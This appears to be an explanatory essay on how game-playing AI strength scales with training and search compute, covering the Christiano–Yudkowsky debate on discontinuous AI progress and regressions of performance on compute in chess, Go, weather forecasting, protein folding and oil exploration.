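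On an 11×11 board, the formula predicts that perfect play would take 49 times as much compute as on the 9×9 board. Jones stopped at 9×9 because it was the largest board on which MoHex plays perfectly. On larger boards he would have had no fixed reference point for the ratings and no way to tell when a program had reached perfect play. Chess and full-size Go have the same problem, since nobody knows how far today's best programs are from perfect play.

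### Exchanging training for search

Jones also varied the size of the search at test time on the 9×9 board, from one position to 512. A larger search could substitute for training. A program with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same rating, until the search had shrunk to one position and could not be reduced further. Language models allow a similar tradeoff between training and test-time compute.

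The compute figures in this example are made up, but the exchange rate is Jones's. All three programs have the same rating.

| Program | Training compute (operations) | Test-time compute per move (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^9 |
| B | 10^15 | 3 × 10^8 |
| C | 10^16 | 2 × 10^7 |

Program C takes 9 × 10^15 more operations to train than B but uses 2.8 × 10^8 fewer on every move, so its total falls below B's after about 32 million moves, or roughly a million games at 30 moves each. For a single match, A needs by far the fewest operations in total, because its long searches add almost nothing to the operations used to train it. A forecaster who knows only how much compute went into training could miss a strong program whose makers chose to use a lot of compute on one match.

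Jones was surprised that training compute and test-time compute were so easy to trade for each other, because he had thought test-time compute was much cheaper. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

Neumann and Gros found a limit to this exchange in Connect Four. They gave fully trained programs the same test-time compute per move, so programs with larger networks could search fewer positions. Larger networks still played better up to a certain size, beyond which they searched too few positions for the trend to continue. With more test-time compute, the trend held up to larger sizes. The best network size therefore depends on how much compute is available during play.

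### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros chose two very different games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, a player has at most seven possible moves in a position. In Pentago, players place a token and then rotate a quarter of the board, which gives them up to 288 possible moves, but games are shorter. The researchers trained networks with layers of 4 to 256 neurons, repeated each run six times, and rated 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

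| Relationship | Exponent, Connect Four | Exponent, Pentago | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength and network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | About 350 Elo points |
| Strength and training compute, with the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 | About 220 Elo points |
| Best network size and training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | A network about 4.2 times as large |

If strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, then the best network size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The sizes of the programs that made the best use of their compute matched this prediction. If the compute needed to evaluate a position is proportional to network size, a team with ten times the compute should make its network about 4.2 times as large and generate about 2.4 times as much training data.

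The best use of a fixed amount of compute is therefore to train a fairly large network and stop well before it has finished improving. The networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are much smaller than the best size on this line. If the law applied to them, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute by making the networks up to a hundred times as large. Neumann and Gros are careful about this claim, because Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. DeepMind may also have chosen small networks because they run faster in a match.

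Connect Four and Pentago have nearly the same exponents, which led Neumann and Gros to suggest that there may be a whole class of games that share them. Hex doesn't belong to this class. To gain 500 points, a Hex program needs about ten times the training compute, while a Connect Four or Pentago program needs almost 190 times. Neumann and Gros don't know why. One possible reason is that Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks, while they varied only the width. The game itself may also matter. Neumann and Gros used mostly standard settings for the training method, and warn that better tuning could change the exponents. Using the slope from Hex to predict gains in Connect Four would have given badly wrong results, even though both slopes come from AlphaZero-style programs.

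Neumann and Gros checked for self-play bias better than Jones did. They used a perfect Connect Four solver to create opponents of many strengths by adding different amounts of randomness to its moves. When they calculated ratings only from games involving these opponents, the exponent for network size hardly changed. In this case, at least, the exponent wasn't an effect of similar programs playing each other.

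The pattern may also extend beyond two-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers programs that each learn a task alone, where raw scores need not rise smoothly with compute. It rates these programs through simulated contests between them and fits a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of training compute.

Steady gains in strength can be irrelevant to a particular forecast. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines may be able to keep improving over many orders of magnitude of compute, but they can already beat any human.

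### Why larger networks help, and where they did worse

Neumann and Gros (2024) looked for the origin of these scaling laws in how often each position occurs. In ordinary language, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. Under this pattern, called Zipf's law, the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n^α, with α close to 1. Positions in Connect Four and Pentago games between the trained programs follow the same law, with α between about 0.8 and 1.

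Much of this pattern comes from the way games branch. Every game of Connect Four begins with an empty board. If players choose moves at random, each of the seven positions after the first move occurs in one seventh of games, and each of the 49 two-move sequences occurs in one forty-ninth. When positions are ranked from most to least common, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Researchers had already found this pattern in the openings that people play in chess and Go. AlphaZero-style programs learn without human games, so human taste in openings can't be the only cause.

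A theory of language models connects Zipf's law to scaling laws. It assumes that a network learns separate small tasks, the most common first, and that each takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A larger network has room for rarer tasks, but these come up less often, so the gains follow a power law.

Neumann and Gros found partial support for this in games. Their networks evaluated the most common positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and took a solver the longest to work out. They also varied how randomly the programs chose moves, which changes how often each position occurs. The slope of strength against network size changed too, even over a range where move quality stayed the same. But the relationship wasn't the straight line that the theory predicts, and accuracy fell gradually from common to rare positions instead of dropping suddenly where a network ran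 out of capacity.

In two other games, checkers and Oware (in which players sow and capture seeds), ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the larger Oware networks had not reached perfect play.

Neumann and Gros trace the decline to how these games end. Players remove pieces until one side has none left, so the number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks. Many games therefore pass through the same nearly empty boards, which become some of the most common positions in the training data. The larger Oware networks evaluated these endings more accurately than the smaller ones did, but were worse at early positions. The accuracy they gained matters less than the accuracy they lost, because a short search can solve a simple ending anyway, while a mistake in the opening can decide the game.

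The largest Oware network first learned the early positions and then partly forgot them. One hypothesis is that the correct evaluation of an ending hardly changes during training, while that of an early position keeps changing as the players improve. However, the evidence is less clear in checkers, and removing all the late positions from the training data isn't enough to solve the problem in Oware. Chess and Go games usually end with many pieces or stones on the board, so this cause shouldn't affect them. Still, a line fitted to the smaller Oware networks would have predicted gains where the larger ones got worse.

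### How far a fitted curve can reach

Because real curves bend, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula made of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend it is:

y = a + b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g × f)

Here x is the amount of compute (or data, or network size) and y is the measure of performance. The limit that y approaches is a, and b sets the scale. The exponent is c well before x reaches d, and c + g well after. The value of f determines how sharp the bend is.

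They tested the formula on Jones's test-time data for a network with two layers of 128 neurons. When fitted to the smaller searches, it closely predicted the held-out ratings for larger ones. The same approach worked on Neumann and Gros's Connect Four data, with training compute, training data or network size as x.

These tests are encouraging, but they cover a narrow range. Jones's searches ranged from one position to 512, and the fit used part of that range. With enough bends, the formula can match any smooth curve, so only the held-out points count as evidence. Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with its rivals on image and language tasks, where it usually gave the best predictions, but they don't report such a comparison for the games.

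They also showed how a prediction can fail. The performance curve of a network learning to add four-digit numbers bent sharply at around 415 training examples, where the network began to improve much faster. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they included results from networks trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed results from 415 examples, almost exactly where the bend is. Nobody can currently predict a sharp bend that lies well beyond the available data.

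### A chess engine from 2026

Braun trained an AlphaZero-style chess engine from random play on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Training took 2.5 days and cost $43.20 in rent, excluding the experiments used to design the system. The program played 3.25 million games and ran roughly 100 billion simulations. Braun then rated the trained network in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which he limited to fixed numbers of positions per move so that he could use published ratings for each limit.

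| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain from row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

Search adds 1,593 points without further training, but the last tenfold increase in searches adds only 137. A forecaster who extended the line between the ratings at 100 and 1,000 searches would have predicted about 3860 at 100,000, roughly 600 points too high.

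The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The confidence intervals are about 50 points on either side of each rating, so the last two gains may be equal. Braun also ran the longer searches with several simulations at once, which saves time but bases each one on slightly less information. These effects are much too small to explain the overall decline.

A better network plays better at any given number of searches per move. Braun trained a second network, with 13.4 times fewer parameters, on the large network's stored games. It reached a rating of 2873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the large network reached 2925 with 1,000. Each search takes less compute with the small network, but not a hundred times less.

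More training of the same kind would probably not help much either. When Braun continued training, the results suggested possible gains of tens rather than hundreds of points. A larger network that started from the finished one caught up with it but didn't clearly surpass it. He thinks closing the remaining gap of about 400 points to the top of his Stockfish scale would require changes to the training setup, such as much larger networks or deeper searches in the practice games.

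In his earlier attempts, changes to the network, the training data and the efficiency of the system produced large gains over five rounds of development, each with its own training curve. A curve fitted to one round couldn't have predicted the next, because the later changes weren't in its data. For the same reason, a curve fitted to Go programs before AlphaGo couldn't have predicted the effect of neural networks.

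Braun also couldn't tell in advance which changes would help. In one test he used short searches for most practice moves and full searches for a few, a method that had made training more efficient in the Go program KataGo. It didn't do the same in chess, where games are shorter and he had to discard too many positions from the training data. He also tried letting the program decide how much to search in each position. For the same compute, the resulting training data agreed better with very deep searches, but the programs that learned from it were 60 to 100 points weaker.

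## The dispute over what chess and Go imply for forecasting AI

A fitted curve can't predict the effect of an untried method, so a forecaster also needs some idea of how much new methods usually add. In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long online discussion, which Ajeya Cotra and another AI forecaster, Carl Shulman, joined. Their main question was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual work as well as a person, would arrive gradually or in a jump.

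Christiano expected AI to improve much as semiconductors and solar panels have, with jumps becoming rarer as more people and money enter the field. Yudkowsky expected AGI to differ from earlier technologies, and he thought people who favor smooth trends can always find an industry that shows one. The best data they had to argue over came from Go.

### Christiano's calculation

In the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano measures progress in Go in handicap stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached 4 or 5 dan amateur by 2012. By his reading of DeepMind's ratings, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, which was close to the trend, and one of those stones came from extra compute during play. DeepMind's best program of 2017 was another 8 stones stronger. Christiano calls this program AlphaZero,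 but the paper he cites describes AlphaGo Zero. He estimated that Go was then 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, with about 3 of them due to compute, and that this was a lead of six years, or perhaps five.

After Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones, Christiano did the sum again in Elo points:

1. Before AlphaGo, programs gained about 200 points a year.
2. The 2017 program was about 3,200 points above the 2012 one, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate.
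3. It took five years, so Go was 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. At least two of those years came from more hardware during play, and self-play exaggerates differences between the strongest programs. That left seven to nine years.

He later added that his best guess, all things considered, was ten years, without showing how he got there. The general formula is:

lead = (total gain − gain from hardware) / earlier yearly gain − years elapsed

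The table applies it to the 3,200 points and five years. The 400 points come from Christiano's two years of hardware progress, at 200 points per year. The 690 points come from the three stones in his first estimate, at DeepMind's 230 points per stone.

| Earlier gain per year | Lead with no deduction (years) | Lead after deducting 400 points | Lead after deducting 690 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
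| 200 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 230 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 300 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

His first answer, six years, is in the third row. Lowering the earlier rate from 230 to 200 points and deducting less for hardware would raise it to nine years. The evidence on early Go programs is too limited to rule out the top and bottom rows.

The 400-point deduction for hardware is also hard to interpret, because the old trend already included faster computers. The calculation is fair if the 400 points cover only hardware gains beyond the usual growth. But if they cover everything hardware contributed, we should compare the remaining lead with past gains from software alone. Grace attributed around half of the earlier progress to hardware, which would leave about 100 points a year for software and put AlphaGo Zero's methods 23 years ahead. On the other hand, Christiano deducts only the compute used during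 play. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from training compute that no earlier Go team had paid for, and his calculation still counts that strength as part of the lead.

Self-play bias could reduce the lead considerably. The gap between AlphaGo Zero and the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui accounts for about 2,000 of the 3,200 points, and those ratings come largely from games between DeepMind's own programs. In chess, Stockfish's developers measured a rating gap two-thirds larger in self-play than against a wide range of opponents. If self-play inflated DeepMind's ratings as much, the lead would drop from 11 years to about seven before any deduction for hardware.

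Christiano also distinguished between DeepMind's win over the champion and its progress beyond that level. He thought the win itself came only slightly early, but judging by the ratings, it seems to have come about four years early. Crazy Stone, the strongest older program in DeepMind's tournament, was rated 1929, which fits Christiano's 3,200-point gap. A program that started at that rating in 2012 and gained 200 points a year would have reached 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level, around 2020, but AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016. Christiano later conceded that he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee's level.

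### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had tried different units after the fact until the progress looked predictable, and he asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the difference that one stone makes between strong amateurs. He added that the graph showing a stone a year dated from 2014 (Grace's survey, which he had linked, is from December 2013). Either date is before AlphaGo, so nobody chose the unit to make AlphaGo look ordinary. But the conversion of 230 Elo points per stone came from DeepMind in 2016, and Christiano didn't fully trust it. Yudkowsky was also partly right that the choice of unit affects the result, since Christiano's estimate rose when he switched to Elo.

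Yudkowsky also doubted that programs had been 5 dan in 2012, and wondered whether they had earned the rank under narrow conditions, such as particular time limits. Christiano didn't address this. The doubt weakens the claim that the first AlphaGo was close to the trend, because that claim depends on how strong the 2012 programs were. It matters little for the 3,200 points, which come from games between programs.

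Yudkowsky called the rise from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional "a HELL of a leap" for four years. Christiano had argued that the leap was smaller than it sounds because professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones. But on DeepMind's scale, the distance from Crazy Stone to Lee Sedol is nearly seven amateur stones, so the close spacing of professional ranks explains only part of Yudkowsky's surprise.

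Christiano's more general explanation for the jump was that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go. DeepMind put far more engineering into its first version than any earlier team had, and a large team entering a neglected field can make progress quickly. He expected fewer surprises in AI as a whole, where companies were already spending heavily.

Yudkowsky didn't trust investors to find every opportunity in time. That week, share prices were falling sharply over troubles at the Chinese company Evergrande that he had read about several weeks earlier. He thought that if financial markets can react late to public news, companies can also miss a large advance in AI.

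Christiano's explanation also depends on how broadly one defines the field. Few people worked on Go programs, but many worked on neural networks, and AlphaGo's advance came from combining the two. A forecaster would have expected jumps if they looked only at spending on Go, but not if they looked at spending on neural networks. The same ambiguity applies to AGI, since a small group could find a method that the rest of a crowded field had neglected.

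### Shulman's bet

Shulman bet on AlphaGo before it played Lee Sedol, and he explains why in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript of the next part of the same discussion. A large part of his case was Christiano's analysis of the earlier Go trend and the enormous increase in spending on Go software when DeepMind arrived. He also extrapolated from the version that beat Fan Hui and considered how DeepMind would decide when to attempt a match.

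The bet shows that someone could use spending and past ratings to predict the result correctly. The trend alone pointed to about 2020, so Shulman also needed to know about DeepMind's money and the Fan Hui result. The Fan Hui result would have persuaded many people by itself.

Shulman agreed with Christiano about jumps. He described hardware progress as quite continuous and software progress as similar in size and "not drastically jumpy (like 10 year gains in 1)." He thought this was especially true of measures that large industries care about. Go came fairly close to such a jump. DeepMind's ratings rose 2,041 points in the two years between the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and AlphaGo Zero, a gain that would have taken ten years at the old rate. Self-play inflates that gain, but it is still much faster than anything in the chess record. Go was also a small field with almost no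 market, so it doesn't contradict Shulman's claim about large industries.

When Yudkowsky asked what would convince him that he was wrong, Shulman named sharp bends in the performance curves for automated programming or problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The bends would have to come from a local discovery with much more impact than the Transformer, not from more compute. Yudkowsky agreed that his view made such bends more likely, but declined to predict them for the next three years. He also doubted that a sharp improvement needed a discovery bigger than the Transformer. This made the test hard to use, although Christiano and Yudkowsky later gave odds on an AI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

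### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures each discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, with researchers using their judgment to extrapolate the trend. It treats measures that start at zero separately, since the first scooter of a new model would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years were rare across all technologies. The researchers had confirmed around five and knew of several other probable cases.

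Their chess example is the jump on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which they date to 2007 and measure at a bit over five years of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, dates the same jump to 2008, measures it at four years, and finds none above ten years between 1984 and 2018. The difference shows how much a measurement can change with the choice of data and trend line.

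Grace traced this jump, the largest in the best chess record, partly to new test machines, which added about 120 points. If the usual gain was about 50 points a year, a jump equal to four years of gains is about 200 points, and the new machines account for more than half of it. The software's share would then equal less than two years of usual gains. This calculation probably subtracts too much for hardware, because earlier changes of machine also contributed to the usual gain.

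Yudkowsky had guessed, without a strong opinion, that chess ratings would jump with Deep Blue, level off, and jump again with DeepMind's programs. The Swedish list can't be used to test the guess about Deep Blue, which ran on special chips, because the list covers programs on standard computers. Christiano noted that the list had only just begun to include neural networks. According to Adrien (2024), the top rating had reached 3586 by November 2024, still on the straight line that ratings had followed since the 1980s. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero were four points apart.

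AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity, and doubted that one case among many areas of AI should change expectations much. As the earlier table shows, Go's lead could be more or less than ten years. That lead also depends on treating everything DeepMind did between 2015 and 2017 as one advance, while AI Impacts measures single advances. So a forecaster can accept all the ratings and still classify Go as either one of the rare large jumps or several smaller ones.

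### How much time a doubling of compute saves

Yudkowsky guessed that twice as much hardware might bring AGI three months earlier. Christiano asked whether three months of software progress is often worth a doubling of compute, and guessed that it takes about a year. He pointed to image recognition, where the compute needed to train a network to a fixed standard had halved in a little over a year. He expected slower software progress on most other tasks.

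If software multiplies the efficiency of compute by g each year, the time it needs to match a doubling is:

years = log 2 / log g

Christiano's guess is that software efficiency doubles every year, while Yudkowsky's figure of three months means a sixteenfold improvement a year. The more recent estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the efficiency of training language models improves tenfold a year, which means it doubles every 3.6 months. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's figure, but the estimate's uncertainty range of 2 to 50 times a year allows doubling times from twelve months down to about two.

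These figures concern the training of existing kinds of program, but Yudkowsky was talking about progress towards a kind that didn't exist. He expected software to matter more and more as AGI came closer, and measurements on language models can't confirm that part of his claim.

### Felten's argument from chess ratings

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Around the start of 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to dispute this on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. He observed that computing capacity and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially since the 1980s, but ratings had risen only linearly. If designing machines is like chess, exponentially better designers would also make only linear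 progress.

He put this as an equation. Suppose a machine of intelligence I improves its own design at a rate proportional to the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k × log I

Over a long time T, intelligence then grows roughly as T × log T, only slightly faster than linearly. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design has such diminishing returns, but said that nobody can know for sure.

The argument depends on treating Elo as the natural measure of output. If we use playing strength γ instead, the same reasoning gives very different results. The table shows what happens if a machine's speed at improving itself depends on its intelligence the way playing strength depends on compute.

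| Speed of improvement proportional to | Slope in Elo points per tenfold increase in compute | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| log I | Any constant slope, with Elo as the measure | Slightly faster than linear |
| I^0.5 | 200, the Deep Blue team's planning figure | With the square of time |
| I | 400 | Exponential |
| I^1.3 | About 510, as Jones found for Hex | Towards infinity in a finite time |

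The pattern in the last row can't continue forever, and Felten had argued in an earlier post that growth couldn't literally become infinite. But the choice of scale determines whether the forecast is slow progress or an explosion. We can't learn from chess which scale suits machine design, because an Elo rating predicts who will win a game and doesn't measure how fast the winner could invent something.

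Felten's graph also combines the effects of faster machines and better programs, so it can't reveal the returns to either one.

### Yudkowsky on brains and reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already considered the argument for logarithmic returns. He borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In his analogy, k is the return when an AI invests its thinking in improving itself. If k is below one, improvement dies out, which he calls an intelligence fizzle. If k is slightly above one, AI grows at a manageable pace, as the world economy does. An explosion occurs if k is well above one and the returns come quickly.

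In the fizzle case, an AI that invests an amount of work w gains log(w). It then reinvests the gain and reaches log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the first three results are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, so reinvestment soon adds almost nothing. Felten's equation gives a less pessimistic result because he assumes that the machine keeps working and that the logarithm limits its speed, whereas in the fizzle case it limits the total gain.

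Yudkowsky replies that human evolution is evidence against any theory in which linear gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and our ancestors didn't need a hundredfold increase in brain size to become human. He also sees no sign that each further improvement took evolution ten times as long. Brains grew as their "algorithms" improved, which suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more useful.

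This is a reasonable answer to the fizzle, but it provides little evidence about the returns to hardware alone. Yudkowsky himself attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to algorithms. Chess programmers have also made large gains without more hardware, and each unchanged program still shows diminishing returns to compute. No measure comparable to Elo exists for early humans, so nobody can tell whether their progress was linear.

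Brain size is also a poor measure of compute. Shulman pointed out that doubling the number of neurons makes a rodent's brain about three times as heavy, but a primate's only slightly more than twice as heavy. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as an elephant's, even though the elephant's weighs twice as much. He took this as some evidence that primates had gained from better hardware, and Christiano thought the number of neurons was the main difference between humans and chimpanzees. If they are right, Yudkowsky's example understates the contribution of hardware.

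Yudkowsky also uses chess to argue that better software matters more than better hardware. He claims that a modern program on a ten-year-old computer will usually outperform a ten-year-old program on a modern computer, and definitely will in chess. Later reruns of chess engines support this claim over a longer period. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 is rated about 3000 on an ordinary computer from 1997, well above Rebel 6's rating on modern hardware. By Christiano's estimate, however, hardware mattered more in the 1995 computer championship.

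Another chess example is relevant to AI forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky notes that the program Rybka 3 played far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second. A crude estimate for the brain is 10^16 operations a second, more than three million times as many. Kasparov's brain didn't evolve to play chess, so its total computing power is a bad guide to how much chess requires. Yudkowsky expects a similar inefficiency when people do science, but we can't tell from Rybka's speed how large it is.

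### Cheap compute and credit for progress

Some forecasters conclude that hardware has driven most of the progress in AI, because the compute that researchers use has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Others object that if performance rises with the logarithm of compute, even an enormous fall in the price of compute may produce only a modest improvement.

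The objection is correct but incomplete. The fall in hardware prices isn't enough to determine hardware's share of the gain in chess, because that share also depends on the total gain. At Stockfish 8's average slope of 174 points per tenfold increase in computing, a thousandfold fall in price adds about 520 points for the same spending. That is about half of the gain if chess programs improved by 1,000 points over the same period, and about a sixth if they improved by 3,000.

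Comparing compute with the number of researchers doesn't settle the question either. Software can improve even when the number of researchers stays constant, because the same people can find better methods every year. Compute and the number of researchers have also grown together, so their effects are hard to separate without experiments.

A stronger argument for emphasising hardware is that each method improves with compute over a certain range, beyond which extra compute adds little, and new methods often extend that range. On this view, programmers mainly keep performance rising as machines get faster, and much of what looks like software progress depends on hardware. Newer versions of Stockfish do gain more from extra search than older ones. But forecasters can use this argument to extrapolate from compute only if new methods arrive on time and performance keeps rising with compute at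 about the same overall rate. That didn't happen in Go, where programmers waited decades for a method that could make good use of more compute, and then made many years' worth of progress in a few.

As an extreme case, Yudkowsky said in the 2021 discussion that he doubted GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would begin to improve itself even with a billion times as long to think. Christiano agreed that it wouldn't. If a program can't do a task with any amount of compute, the slope of performance against compute is zero, and the price of chips doesn't help predict when someone will write a program that can.

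## Returns to computing power in chess, Go, weather, protein folding and oil exploration

Chess and Go can guide forecasts for other tasks only if those tasks respond to compute in a similar way. Thompson and colleagues looked for a common pattern in chess, Go, temperature forecasting, protein structure prediction and offshore oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. They concluded that compute explains 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance, and that steady gains in all five fields have required exponential growth in compute.

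### The records behind the lines

The chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to Komodo 13.1, which played in the 2019 computer world championship. Compute is measured in positions per second. The Go data begin in 1990 because few records survive of the hardware that earlier programs used. Thompson and colleagues took many of the Go results from a tournament database and asked the developers for missing figures.

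The weather data come from NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans. Its supercomputers divide the atmosphere into boxes and use physical equations to calculate how the air in each box changes. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute, so a tenfold increase in compute makes each side only about 2.15 times shorter. Forecasters also run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the compute needed by another 50 to 100. Performance is measured by the average error in the predicted daily maximum and minimum temperatures. For forecasts three days ahead, this error fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

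A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. In a regular competition called CASP, research groups predict proteins' shapes from their sequences, and the organisers score the predictions from 0 to 100 against laboratory measurements. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from these competitions and could work out the compute for only five systems, including DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. The figure for AlphaFold 1 is a guess that it used four times as much compute as a similar program.

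Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and use supercomputers to turn the echoes into a map of the rock. The performance measure is the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil or gas. The study was meant to cover four companies, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's success rate seemed implausible because it often jumped between 0 and 100 percent from year to year.

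| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Observations | Variance explained | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% | 180 points |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% | 396 points |
| Temperature, three days ahead | Error 0.33 °F lower | 22 | 94% | 0.19 °F |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% | 5.8 points |
| BP's drilling success | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85%, after removing a time trend | 37 percentage points |

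The slopes for chess and Go are almost equal. The slope for temperature hardly changes with forecast length, staying between 0.30 and 0.36 degrees for forecasts three to seven days ahead, although the fit is looser for the longer forecasts.

The figure for BP is much harder to interpret. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 tenfold increases. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, its success rate should have risen by about 228 points, which is impossible. The 43-point estimate makes sense only in combination with the time trend. Thompson and colleagues estimate that with constant compute, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year, or almost 300 points over the period, because companies drill the easy sites first. The logarithm of BP's compute also rose nearly linearly over time, which makes the effect of compute very hard to separate from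 the trend.

### From a fitted line to a forecast error

Thompson and colleagues don't say how accurate a forecast from their lines would be. The rough calculation below uses their published figures but is not their result.

1. Chess programs typically lie 180 Elo points from the line and Go programs 396. If the distances follow a bell curve, 95 percent of programs lie within 1.96 times that distance, or about 350 points in chess and 775 in Go.
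2. Dividing by the slopes gives 1.5 tenfold increases in compute for chess and 3.2 for Go. These are factors of about 30 and 1,400.
3. Compute grew by 0.14 tenfolds a year in chess (38 percent) and 0.29 in Go (95 percent). Dividing by these rates gives the error in years.

As a formula:

error in years = 1.96 × typical distance / (slope × tenfolds of compute per year)

| Field | 95% range | In tenfolds of compute | Tenfolds per year | In years |
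|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | ±350 points | 1.5 | 0.14 | ±10 |
| Go | ±775 points | 3.2 | 0.29 | ±11 |
| Temperature, three days ahead | ±0.37 °F | 1.1 | 0.18 | ±6 |

A forecaster who knew the correct trend line and exactly how much compute future programs would use could therefore still be wrong by a decade in chess or Go. Go programs scatter more widely around their trend line, but their compute grew about twice as fast as chess programs' compute, so the error in years is about the same.

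On the chess trend line, a program reaches Kasparov's rating of about 2850 when it examines roughly 20 million positions a second. Deep Blue examined 200 million, ten times as many, and only narrowly beat him. At the historical rate, a tenfold increase took about seven years, so someone using this line would have predicted a champion about seven years too early. That error is well within the range, even though the line was fitted with hindsight.

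The range may be too wide for some purposes because the data include ordinary programs as well as each year's best. A forecast of the record alone might be more accurate. But a real forecaster also has to predict compute, and the calculation assumes that future programs will scatter around the line as past ones did.

### What "explains" means here

The percentages of variance explained measure how closely the points follow the line, not the share of progress that compute caused. The fit can be loose even when compute seems to account for almost all of the trend. In Go the figure is only 49 percent, yet multiplying the slope by the growth of compute gives 71 Elo points a year, or 85 percent of the 84 points a year that programs gained on average (over a somewhat longer period). In chess the same calculation gives 34 of 37.6 points a year.

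Even this larger share may be spurious, because compute and performance both rose over time. In the weather data, the calendar year alone predicts 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Almost anything else that grew steadily from the 1970s would therefore fit the temperature errors about as well, including the number of weather satellites or the years programmers had spent on the model. Better algorithms also tend to arrive with bigger machines, and the regression counts the gains from both as gains from compute.

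A common way to check for this problem is to compare changes instead of levels. If compute matters, performance should improve most when compute grows most. Thompson and colleagues ran this test in an appendix.

| Field | Slope from levels | Slope from changes | Variance in changes explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Elo) | 242 | 93 | 3% |
| Go (Elo) | 246 | 209 | 24% |
| Temperature, three days ahead (°F) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 37% |
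| Temperature, five days ahead (°F) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Protein folding (points) | 6.7 | 7.5 | 95%, from four changes |
| BP's drilling success (percentage points) | 43 | 22 | 18% |

Go's result holds up best in this test. The chess slope falls by more than half and is not significant at the 5 percent level, and for temperatures four to seven days ahead the effect can't be distinguished from zero. The researchers call this a demanding test because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Errors in individual ratings also matter more in small changes than in a sixty-year trend. The low slopes show how much the high ones depend on the shared trend, but they don't show that compute had little effect.

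Five protein-folding systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. With so few observations and a reported standard error of 1.47, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 11 points per tenfold increase in computing power. The estimated growth of computing power in this field is even less certain, because its standard error is larger than the estimate.

The five systems also used different methods. AlphaFold relied on neural networks trained on known protein structures, but its whole advantage counts as a return to compute in the trend line. The Go trend line has the same weakness because it includes programs from before and after the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search, as well as AlphaGo.

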